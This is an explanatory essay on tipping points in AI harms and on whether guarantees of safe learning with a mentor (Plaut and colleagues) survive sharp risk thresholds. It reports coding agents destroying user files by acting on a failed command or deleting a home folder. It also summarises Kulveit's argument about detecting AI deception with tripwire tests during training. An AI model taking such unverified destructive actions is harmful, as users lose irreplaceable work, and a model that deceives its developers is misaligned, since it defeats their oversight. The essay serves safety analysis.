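# Tipping points in AI harms and the smoothness assumptions of safety guarantees

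## Smooth risk, thresholds and irreversible harm

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change moves a system into a different lasting state. Climate scientists use the term for ice sheets and ocean currents, and ecologists use it for populations that collapse. Some mathematical guarantees that an AI system will avoid catastrophe assume that risk changes gradually, so that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly safe in a similar one. If harms from AI systems have tipping points, two situations that look almost identical may carry very different risks, and these guarantees may fail.

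In a small example from July 2025, a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, a Google AI agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new sub-folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed. On Windows, if the destination folder is missing, the command to move a file gives the file the folder's name instead. The agent moved the files one by one to the same missing folder, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last survived.

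If the folder had existed, the same commands would have moved the files and harmed nothing. The published accounts depend on Gupta's own reconstruction, which attributes the failure to the agent not checking whether its first command had worked. Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding agent, on why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that records where a user's personal folder is, to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Deleting a temporary folder is routine, but the same operation can destroy years of work if it is applied to a personal folder.

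These harms are modest, but they count as catastrophes in the sense the theory uses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the word to any irreparable harm, whatever its size, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

### Three shapes of risk

The risk function assigns a chance of catastrophe to each pair of situation and action. Plaut and colleagues work with the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe, which is one minus the risk. The two functions are equally steep, because where one rises by 0.2, the other falls by 0.2.

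An agent does not know its risk function and cannot safely learn it by experiment. Most learning algorithms try many actions and keep what works, which is fine when every mistake is recoverable. When some mistakes are irreversible, the agent has to judge untried cases from cases it already knows. That inference is only as reliable as the assumed limit on how much risk can change from one case to the next.

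Continuity is the weakest such limit. A function is continuous if its output changes by as little as one likes, provided that the input changes by little enough. The definition does not specify how little is enough. Lipschitz continuity does: the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, where L is a fixed number, the Lipschitz constant. For a risk function r and a fixed action, the condition is

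|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of situations x and x′.

Suppose that a single number describes the situation and that the action stays the same. Risk might rise gently, from 0 to 1 at an even rate over a distance of 10, so that L is 0.1. An agent that knows of one situation with zero risk can then be sure that every situation within 0.1 of it has a risk of at most 1%.

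If risk instead rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001, the function is still continuous and L is still finite, at 1,000. The same 1% assurance holds only within 0.00001 of the known case, a ten-thousandth as far as before. At a distance of 0.01, the formula allows risk to differ by up to 10, which is useless as a bound because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

No finite L can accommodate a true jump in risk. If risk is 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards, two situations 0.001 apart on either side of it require an L of at least 1,000. Two that are a millionth apart require at least a million, and the required L grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Knowing that one situation is safe therefore never shows that its neighbours are safe, however near they are.

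Risk can fail to be Lipschitz continuous even if it never jumps. If risk grows as the square root of the distance past some point, it is 0.01 at a distance of 0.0001, an average slope of 100. At a distance of 0.00000001, it is 0.0001, an average slope of 10,000. The average slope grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant L. Ruling out jumps is therefore not enough for a safety argument that needs a Lipschitz constant.

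The value of L also depends on how one measures distance. An L of 1,000 per kilometre is the same as an L of 1 per metre, so L should be judged relative to the distances between situations an agent actually meets. The choice of what to include in the description matters even more. In Gupta's case, a description that omits whether the folder exists makes the safe case and the disastrous one identical. The distance between them is then zero, and no L can cover their difference in risk. Adding a coordinate that is 1 if the folder exists and 0 if it does not puts the two cases at least 1 apart, so an L of 1 covers them.

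### Steps, and rises that look like steps

Jan Kulveit's post *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) opens by comparing the Heaviside step function, which goes from one value to another with nothing in between, with a continuous curve that rises very steeply over an interval of 0.001. The two look the same from far enough away, but Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, considers them fundamentally different and thinks that much of the disagreement about AI safety comes down to which of them people expect.

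His reason is that if the ability to deceive grows continuously, even if steeply, some models will have a tendency to deceive but be bad at it. Kulveit imagines a developer who tests a large model throughout its training on "tripwire" tasks, which give it opportunities to deceive. On the continuous view, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to deadly in one training step, so the developer sees clumsy attempts first and can slow down or stop. If the ability jumped instead, the developer would see no warning signs before the jump.

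Several readers replied that continuity helps less than this. One imagined a new learning algorithm that reaches a preschooler's level in its first day of training and superintelligence in its second. That curve has no jump, but it offers few of the benefits on Kulveit's list. Kulveit answered that a developer with sensible oversight could still halt the training in between, and that a system able to learn so fast would probably have had noticeable forerunners. Another commenter argued that a continuous change is as bad as a jump once it outpaces people's ability to observe and respond. This seems the better test, and the numbers above support it, since a finite L is of little use if the cases an agent can learn from are too far apart for that value of L.

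Kulveit's curves mostly plot an AI system's abilities against time or training, whereas the risk function compares one situation with another. Smoothness along one axis does not imply smoothness along the other. A coding model may improve gradually for a year and still encounter two nearly identical file systems where its next command would be ruinous in only one. A commenter noted that the choice of axis can also change whether growth looks smooth. If an AI system began to improve itself while its supply of computing power stayed fixed, a plot of its power against that supply would show a jump, while a plot against time would show a gradual rise.

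Another comment under the post is directly relevant to tipping points. Even if a system changes smoothly at every moment, its final outcome can jump when a starting value crosses a critical point.

### What a tipping point is

A chair on a level floor has two stable states, standing and lying on its back, meaning that it returns to either one after a small disturbance. Between them is a balance point. Past that point the chair's own weight pulls it over, and the pull gets stronger as the chair leans further. This is a reinforcing feedback, a change that feeds its own growth. *Permafrost and ice sheets* (Krinner, 2025) explains a similar feedback in ice sheets, where melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which speeds up the melting.

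Two identical chairs are released a millionth of a metre apart, one on each side of the balance point. At first they move almost in step. If the gap between them doubles at every tick of a clock, it reaches about a metre after twenty ticks. At any given tick, a chair's position is a continuous function of where it started, although L has grown to about a million by the twentieth tick. The final outcome, standing or lying, jumps at the balance point. If random tremors shook the floor, a chair released exactly there would fall about half the time, and the chance of a fall would climb from near 0 to near 1 over a short range of starting positions instead of at a single point. Because the risk function is a function of chances, an exact threshold in a system may give it a steep slope rather than a jump.

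Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, defines tipping narrowly as a move from one stable state to another where both are possible over some range of conditions. This overlap causes hysteresis, which means that undoing the change that caused a shift does not undo the shift. If a floor tilts until a chair falls over, levelling the floor does not stand the chair back up. Returning a system to its former state takes a separate change, which Lohmann notes can be larger than the one that tipped it. Some researchers also use the word for a large but temporary excursion, after which the system returns unaided to its single stable state. Such an excursion can still do great damage.

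Systems tip for different reasons. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three, and the chair can illustrate each of them:

- **Bifurcation-induced tipping** happens when the present state loses its stability. The floor tilts slowly, and at some angle standing is no longer a stable position. The chair goes over without a push.
- **Noise-induced tipping** happens when a random shock drives the system out of a state that is still stable. The floor is level, people keep bumping into the chair, and one of the bumps is hard enough.
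- **Rate-induced tipping** happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. The chair stands on a rug. Someone who pulls the rug slowly takes the chair along with it, and someone who yanks it topples the chair, even though the chair could have stood at every spot along the way.

Each of these mechanisms can tip a system alone or in combination with others, and Ashwin and colleagues show all of them in one simple model of the Earth's energy balance. Rate-induced tipping creates a problem for risk functions. The same position of the rug can be harmless or disastrous depending on how quickly it got there, so if the description of the situation leaves out speed, one input has two different risks. As with the missing folder, a fuller description would fix this, but only if someone knows what to include.

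### Abrupt and irreversible

Definitions of tipping points often loosely combine abruptness and irreversibility. OECD's *Climate tipping points and their cascading effects* describes systems as reorganising "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Krinner thinks that the loose definition causes confusion and prefers to consider each property separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did in its 2021 assessment. The IPCC calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale. Abrupt and gradual changes both occur in reversible and irreversible forms.

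The loss of Gupta's files was abrupt and irreversible. The IPCC has high confidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet could change in the same way, with recovery times of decades to millennia. Other abrupt losses are reversible. WinBuzzer describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a production database that its owner later recovered. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one developer who recovered through backups and an investor, Matt Shumer, who reported losing almost all the files on his Mac. Whether an abrupt loss became a catastrophe depended on whether a copy existed, a factor outside the AI system.

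The Greenland ice sheet is the standard example of gradual but irreversible change. The IPCC does not expect it to collapse abruptly, but considers its loss irreversible for millennia. The melting is reversible in its early stages. Krinner explains that the ice can grow back if it has lost little height when the warming ends.

Greenland also shows that the word "abrupt" is ambiguous. It can mean that a change happens fast, or that a small difference in conditions decides whether the change happens at all. Only the second meaning matters for Lipschitz continuity. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt may still have a level of sustained warming below which it survives and above which it eventually melts. A harm that builds up over decades could likewise have a sharp threshold, and its slowness would not make the risk function smooth.

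Conversely, many sharp local thresholds can add up to a fairly smooth total. Permafrost, the permanently frozen soil of the far north, can thaw abruptly in one place as the ground subsides and fills with water. Local conditions vary widely, so each patch has its own threshold, and Krinner knows of no process by which the collapse of one patch sets off its surroundings. He concludes that there is very probably no single temperature at which permafrost across the whole Arctic suddenly starts to thaw. He also warns against picturing one global temperature that divides a safe world from a ruined one, partly because temperatures often have to stay above a threshold for some time before the damage occurs.

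### The argument against smooth guarantees

With these terms in place, the case that tipping points undermine safety guarantees has four premises:

1. Some guarantees that an AI system will avoid catastrophe hold only if risk is smooth.
2. Some of the harms that AI systems can cause have thresholds beyond which nobody can repair them.
3. Those thresholds are sharp enough to void the guarantees.
4. Warning signs will not reveal such a threshold in time to make up for the missing guarantee.

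If all four are true, there are harms against which neither the proof nor careful watching offers protection.

The guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove is a clear instance of the first premise. It applies to an agent that can ask a supervisor, the mentor, for help, and it assumes a form of smoothness they call local generalization. Under this assumption, the loss from using the mentor's action from a similar situation is at most L times the distance between the two situations. The premise covers only some guarantees, though, and a different kind might not need smoothness.

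The second and third premises are easy to confuse, but the second can be true when the third is false. Random shocks can turn a jump into a slope, as can averaging over many local thresholds, and a better description of the situation can separate two cases that had seemed almost identical. The steepness of the remaining slope, relative to the spacing between the cases an agent can learn from, has to be determined empirically for each harm.

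The fourth premise draws on fields that have spent decades trying to detect tipping points in advance. According to Lohmann, the usual warning signals accompany bifurcations in systems that closely track a slowly changing state. They are therefore poor at warning of tipping points caused by shocks or rapid change, and AI development is not slow. But if dependable signals did exist, people could stop before the threshold, as Kulveit's developer does, and losing a mathematical guarantee would matter much less.

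All the premises also have to be true of the same harm, so the argument requires at least one harm that is irreparable, sharply bounded and hard to see coming. Deleting files has a sharp threshold, but a single check for a folder, or a backup, is enough to deal with it. The slow erosion of a social institution might be irreversible but have no sharp threshold.

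## A proof that catastrophe can be avoided when risk is smooth

Suppose an AI system reads X-rays and can consult a doctor who has no time to look at every image. Plaut and colleagues prove that such a system can learn to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the doctor does, while asking about an ever smaller share of the images. The proof requires risk to be smooth in a particular sense and the doctor's way of deciding to be simple enough to learn.

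### The model

At each of T steps, the agent faces a situation and either picks an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take in that situation and takes it. The mentor follows a fixed policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation.

The payoff of a step is the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps. The steps need not be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on there being no earlier catastrophe.

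Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. That is an excellent record if each mistake costs a cent, but if each one carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent's chance of surviving all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. When harm is irreparable, the total loss has to approach zero, not just the average.

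Regret measures this total. Plaut and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. When the mentor is reliable and the gap is small, regret nearly equals the plain difference between the two chances. For example, if the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 98%, the regret is about 0.01. The logarithm matters when both chances are tiny, because the plain difference would then be close to zero even if the agent did far worse than the mentor.

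The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The regret is a sum of losses over all T steps, but it can shrink as T grows because the agent's settings depend on T. An agent with a longer task is more careful from the first step.

The agent never observes its payoffs. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a spot on an X-ray may learn years later whether it was cancer, but not that the chance was 2%. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers, so its behavior doesn't depend on the payoffs. The guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every kind of harm that satisfies the smoothness assumption, and nobody has to tell the agent which harms to worry about.

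However, the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

### Local generalization

Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action in x. In these terms, local generalization requires that

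|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of situations x and x′. Both payoffs on the left belong to the same situation, x. The first is for the action that the mentor would take there, and the second is for the action that the mentor would take in x′. If a doctor ignored a 3 mm spot and L is 0.1 per millimetre, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is at most 0.01 less safe than whatever the doctor would have done about it.

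Lipschitz continuity is a slightly different condition, because it compares one action in two situations. If the mentor always picks the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization with a constant of 2L. To see why, suppose the agent is in x and copies the mentor's action from x′:

- The copied action is at most L times the distance less safe in x than it was in x′.
- In x′ it was the safest action available, so it was at least as safe there as the action that the mentor would take in x.
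- That other action, in turn, is at most L times the distance safer in x than in x′.

The agent therefore loses at most 2L times the distance by copying.

The converse does not hold. If the mentor would do the same thing in both situations, the left side of the formula is zero, no matter how much the risk differs between them. Local generalization therefore restricts risk only for pairs of situations in which the mentor acts differently.

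The agent only has to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones. It does not need to know L or the coordinates that describe a situation. The distances must come from a description in which the assumption holds, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance in that way.

### The algorithm

At the start, the agent has a finite list of candidate policies that approximates every policy the mentor might be following. All candidates have equal weight, and the agent's record of past cases is empty. At each step it does the following:

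1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor a training question. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor.
2. If it asks no training question, it draws one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and works out what that candidate would do.
3. It searches its record for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even the nearest is farther away than a set distance, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the case to the record.
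4. If the nearest such case is close enough, the agent takes the candidate's action without asking.

The training is a version of Hedge, a standard method from 1997 that normally gets feedback at every step. The third step, the safety check, must compare a new case only with past cases where the mentor took the action the candidate proposes. Suppose the set distance is 0.2 mm, and the mentor ignored a 3.0 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 3.4 mm spot. A 3.3 mm spot then comes up. If the candidate would ignore it, the agent asks the mentor, because the closest ignored spot differs in size by 0.3 mm. If the candidate would order a biopsy, the agent goes ahead, because the closest biopsied spot differs by only 0.1 mm. Without the restriction, the agent might ignore the new spot because it is close in size to one the mentor had biopsied.

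### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

A mistake is a step at which the agent acts differently from the mentor. The sum of the losses is at most the number of mistakes times the largest loss from a single mistake. The regret defined with logarithms is at most this sum times a factor of 2 divided by the mentor's lowest payoff, and this factor is close to 2 for a mentor who is almost always safe.

Local generalization limits the loss from a mistake. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in some situation within the set distance, so the agent loses at most L times that distance. This limit holds at every step, regardless of chance.

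Training limits the number of mistakes, because candidates that often disagree with the mentor lose their weight. Plaut and colleagues use a 2024 result by Russo and colleagues, which bounds the expected number of mistakes by 1/p² times the logarithm of the number of candidates, where p is the fraction of steps at which the agent asks a training question. The bound has a further small term if the list contains only an approximation of the mentor's policy. For example, if an agent asks a training question at every tenth step, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 100 times that logarithm, even over a very long run.

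The hardest part of the proof is showing that the safety check does not produce too many questions. Recorded cases can lie closer together than the set distance, so the limited size of the region does not by itself limit their number. Suppose the record contains a biopsy at 3.4 mm, and a candidate would ignore a spot of 3.39 mm. If the record has no ignored spot nearby, the agent asks, the mentor orders a biopsy, and the record then holds two biopsies only 0.01 mm apart. Such crowding happens only if the candidate was wrong, and the training has already limited how often that happens. The other recorded cases with the same mentor action lie at least the set distance apart, so only a limited number fit in the region.

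The set distance therefore controls a trade-off. A shorter distance makes mistakes cheaper but makes more situations unfamiliar.

### What the bounds amount to

Plaut and colleagues set the distance at T^(−2/(2n+1)), where the dimension n is how many numbers describe a situation. The table gives the resulting bounds for a million steps and L = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| | Formula | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
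|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worst mistake | L × T^(−2/(2n+1)) | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Number of mistakes | T^(1/(2n+1)) | 100 | 2 |
| Regret | L × T^(−1/(2n+1)) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions to the mentor | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 | 720,000 |

In one dimension, the agent handles nine steps out of ten alone and adds about one percentage point to the mentor's chance of catastrophe over the million steps. In ten dimensions, it asks the mentor for help on 72% of steps, and with a regret of 0.52, its chance of avoiding catastrophe could still be about 40% lower than the mentor's.

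Only the figure for the worst mistake is exact. The other bounds hide factors that are not small. One such factor, the logarithm of a million, is about 14 and would alone raise the regret in one dimension from 0.01 to 0.14. The figures show how the bounds scale, but they are not safety margins for a real system.

The number of dimensions matters so much because the number of cases needed to fill a space grows exponentially with it. Ten thousand intervals of length 0.0001 cover a line from 0 to 1. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains 10^40 cells of that width, so a million steps can make only a tiny fraction of it familiar, and the set distance has to rise to 0.27. The task would have to be 10^42 steps long to bring the worst mistake in ten dimensions back down to 0.0001 with the agent asking a question at only every tenth step.

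An X-ray image has millions of pixels, and a computer's file system has even more detail. Unless a few numbers capture everything relevant to the risk, the theorem is best read as a proof that safe learning is possible in principle. The algorithm is also slow, because its computing time per step grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates.

### Smooth inputs are something else

The training works only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues rely on two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

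When there are two possible actions, the VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of situations that the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules "order a biopsy for every spot above a certain size" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent, picking the situations one at a time, can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for size cut-offs, because the opponent can keep presenting a point in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still be and then declare the learner's answer wrong.

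The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, it still holds as long as the inputs are *σ-smooth*. With σ-smooth inputs, the opponent chooses a probability distribution over situations, not the exact situation. No set of situations can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, for example, a band that covers 1% of the possible sizes has at most a 10% chance of containing the next spot.

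σ-smoothness limits how tightly situations can cluster. Despite its name, it places no restriction on risk, so situations that fall evenly over a range are σ-smooth even if risk jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle.

Plaut and colleagues also give a separate algorithm for cut-offs in one dimension that works against an opponent who chooses every situation exactly. This algorithm illustrates the guarantee without hidden constants. With a million steps, L = 1 and situations between 0 and 1, the agent divides the range into intervals of length 0.0001. It asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters and repeats that answer there. After using an interval 100 times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet.

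The agent can make a mistake only in an interval that contains the mentor's cut-off. A mistake there adds at most 0.0001 to the loss, and each split of the interval halves that maximum. The total loss is therefore at most 100 × 0.0001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 0.02. The agent asks at most 50,000 questions. The mentor's behaviour changes abruptly at the cut-off, but the guarantee still holds because the risk changes gradually, so the two actions are almost equally safe near the cut-off.

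### Smooth risk alone is not enough

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, no algorithm can both avoid catastrophe and ask the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional construction that has two actions and situations drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

The range is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of the two actions is perfectly safe there. The mentor knows the results and always takes the safe action. The other action is also perfectly safe at both edges of the section, but becomes steadily more dangerous towards the middle, as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a jump in risk. The agent therefore learns nothing about a section from an answer in the one next to it.

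Suppose the agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million steps, L is 1, and there are 100,000 sections. The agent never asks a question in at least 90,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong at about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action adds only 0.0000025 to the regret on average, but the total is about 1.1. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in three, whereas the mentor's is 100%.

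The number of sections must be between the number of questions, Q, and the number of steps, T. If there are too few sections, the agent's questions cover them all. If there are too many, each section is so narrow that mistakes do almost no harm. Plaut and colleagues use √(Q × T) sections, which gives a regret of roughly (L/8) × √(T/Q). Unless the agent keeps asking at a fixed share of the steps, this regret grows without limit and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero.

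The result is useful for separating the two conditions of the main proof rather than as a forecast, since no doctor decides by 100,000 independent coin tosses. Smooth risk limits the harm from each mistake, and a learnable policy keeps mistakes rare. The same paper also proves that a simple policy cannot make up for the loss of local generalization.

### When actions have lasting effects

The first proof compares the agent with the mentor on one shared sequence of situations. In practice, an action also affects which situations come next, and a system that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that has to earn rewards when some actions are irreversible.

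The proof uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody ever resets the agent to its starting point.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that learns only by trying cannot tell them apart beforehand. Under some earlier guarantees, an agent in Hell would count as a success, because all actions there are equally good and it is doing as well as it still can. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor start separately from the same state as the agent and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, nearly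 the largest possible.

In this setting, local generalization means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, instead of taking the action the mentor would take in the current state, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The proof has three parts, each of which builds on an algorithm for an easier problem:

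- **Learning from fewer answers.** The starting point is an ordinary learning algorithm that gets the right answer after every step. The first part of the proof turns it into one that gets answers only at random training questions. If the agent asks at a tenth of the steps, the bound on its mistakes is ten times what it would be for a task consisting of those steps alone.
- **Avoiding catastrophe.** The second part adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states. This recovers the main result of the first paper, but for any suitable learning algorithm and not just Hedge.
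- **Earning reward.** The third part needs no change to the algorithm. If the sum of its losses in the catastrophe model is at most R, its regret in rewards is at most (T + 1) × R.

The last part holds, even though an agent can be perfectly safe and useless, because R has to bound the losses for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These include payoffs chosen to track where the agent is likely to end up, so R also limits how far the probabilities of the agent's states can drift from those of the mentor's. The drift reduces expected reward by at most R at each step, or T × R in total, and the agent's own worse choices reduce it by at most another R.

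For a million steps in one dimension with L = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, R is about 0.03. The agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward and asks about 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions, both numbers rise to about 530,000. The second paper sets the familiarity distance differently from the first, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the dependence on dimension is just as severe. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and consider the algorithm not ready for practical use.

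They suggest that starting with a stock of recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. Another limitation is that the agent cannot learn from near misses. A person who gets seriously ill from bad food will be more careful about food afterwards, but this agent learns only from its mentor. It also needs to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one.

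### Other guarantees that rely on smoothness

An earlier paper by Ortner and Ryabko, from 2012, used a similar Lipschitz condition for worlds with infinitely many states, but assumed that the agent can recover from every error. According to Plaut and colleagues, two guarantees from 2019, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, allow irreversible errors and need no measure of similarity. Both guarantees assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time can ask about each one. Their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are of little use when states rarely repeat.

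Research on safe exploration assumes smoothness but does not use a mentor. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to find the best settings for a system, such as a robot's controller, without testing unsafe ones. It starts with a few settings that the user knows are safe and measures the safety of each setting it tests. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values and their uncertainty, gives a cautious lower estimate of each setting's safety. SafeOpt accepts a new setting as safe only if the lower estimate for an already accepted setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is above the safety limit. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause applied the same approach to agents that move between connected states, such as a rover exploring unknown terrain. These agents must also avoid places with no safe way out.

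These methods need the measured quantity to vary smoothly, but the chance of disaster can jump. For example, a rover may tip over abruptly once the ground is steeper than 30 degrees. SafeOpt's reasoning can cope with that as long as the designers know the 30-degree limit and steepness changes gradually from one place to the next.

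## What a sharp threshold does to the proof

A sharp threshold can leave the agent with almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe, or the guarantee can still hold, depending largely on where the mentor switches from one action to another.

### A hidden pocket of danger

Without local generalization, a single mistake can be fatal no matter how close the agent is to a familiar case. Plaut and colleagues prove that in that setting, any agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps fails in the worst case, even if the mentor follows a very simple rule.

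The construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections and draws situations uniformly at random from that range. The mentor takes action B in one secret section and action A everywhere else, and choosing differently from the mentor always causes a catastrophe. The mentor's rule is defined by a single interval, and the class of such rules has a VC dimension of 2, so the agent could learn the rule if mistakes were not catastrophic.

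Suppose the agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million steps. The proof then uses about 100,000 sections, so the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking in the special one. About ten situations fall in that section during the run, so an agent that takes action A wherever it has not asked will almost certainly make a fatal mistake there. Guessing B in one of the sections where it has not asked is no better, because there are at least 90,000 of them and B is right in only one. The agent therefore has about a 10% chance of surviving, while the mentor always survives. With 100 questions, the agent's chance is about 1%.

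The danger in this construction is a small pocket that could be anywhere. A single boundary is much easier to handle. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor takes A below some cut-off and B above it, and every mistake is still fatal. The agent needs to ask only when a situation lies between the highest point where the mentor has taken A and the lowest point where the mentor has taken B. Everywhere else it already knows what the mentor would do, so it never makes a mistake. If situations are random, this gap shrinks quickly, and the agent asks fewer than 30 questions on average in a million steps. A fatal jump therefore doesn't by itself rule out safe learning.

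This method depends on situations arriving at random. An opponent could place every new situation in the middle of the remaining gap, and the agent would then have to ask every time or gamble. Commercial pressure to operate as close to a limit as possible might have a similar effect.

### The price of a steep rise

If risk rises steeply but L is finite, the guarantee still formally holds. In the main theorem, the bound on regret is proportional to L × T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. If L is ten times as large, the number of steps T must be 10^(2n+1) times as large to give the same bound, which is 1,000 times as large in one dimension and 10^21 times in ten.

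For example, a million steps in one dimension with L = 1 give a bound of about 0.01. With L = 10 the bound is 0.1, and it takes a billion steps to get back to 0.01. The longer task improves the bound only because the agent treats fewer situations as familiar and asks more questions, about 32 million instead of 100,000.

If risk rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001, L is 1,000. At a million steps, each mistake can add 0.1 to the loss, and the agent may make about 100 mistakes. The bound is then 10, which is worthless because the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe could be as low as 1 in 22,000.

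People could also keep the number of steps fixed and make the agent more cautious. The bounds for the separate algorithm for cut-offs on a line have no hidden constants, so they show how many questions this could require. If the algorithm starts with g intervals between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 2LT/g², and it asks at most 5g questions. The table shows what it takes to keep the loss below 0.02 over a million steps.

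| L | Starting intervals | Most questions the agent might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 158,000 |
| 1,000 | 316,000 | 1,580,000 |

In the last row, the limit on questions is higher than the number of steps, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will ever act alone. In ten dimensions, the main algorithm reaches this point much sooner. When L is 1, it asks questions on about 72% of a million steps, and offsetting even a tenfold increase in L would require a training question at every step.

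The agent does not need to know L, but the people who rely on it need an estimate of L to tell whether the bound is 0.01 or 10.

### Where the mentor stops

Local generalization is a weaker condition than smooth risk, so the steepness of risk alone does not determine whether the proof applies. An example that Plaut and colleagues do not discuss shows how much weaker the condition is.

A robotic vehicle is driving towards a cliff. Its situation is its position, a number between 0 and 1, and the edge is at 0.8. Driving on is safe below 0.8 and fatal from 0.8 onwards, while stopping is safe everywhere. The risk of driving on jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, so it is not Lipschitz continuous.

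Suppose the mentor drives on at every position below 0.8 and stops at 0.8 or above. If the agent is at 0.8 and copies what the mentor did at 0.7999, it goes over the edge. The loss is 1 for a distance of 0.0001, and the two positions could be even closer, so no finite L works.

A more cautious mentor stops at 0.7, leaving a margin of 0.1. Copying this mentor is fatal only if the agent is at 0.8 or beyond and copies what the mentor does at a position below 0.7. Any two such positions are more than 0.1 apart, so local generalization holds with L = 10. In general, a mentor who stops a distance m before the edge satisfies the assumption with L = 1/m, even though the risk still jumps.

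The cliff is the same in both cases, and both mentors always choose a perfectly safe action. The guarantee covers only one of them because they stop in different places. A jump in risk therefore doesn't void the guarantee by itself, but it does if the mentor changes actions right at the jump.

Local generalization still holds if the mentor acts the same way on both sides of the edge. A mentor who stops everywhere satisfies it for any L, and so does one who drives on everywhere. Plaut and colleagues exclude the second mentor, however, by requiring that the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls to zero.

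The cautious mentor example also confirms that, for mentors who always pick the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization but not the reverse. A sentence in the main text of an early preprint by Plaut and colleagues gets the direction wrong, but the proposition, its proof, and the later version of the text have it right.

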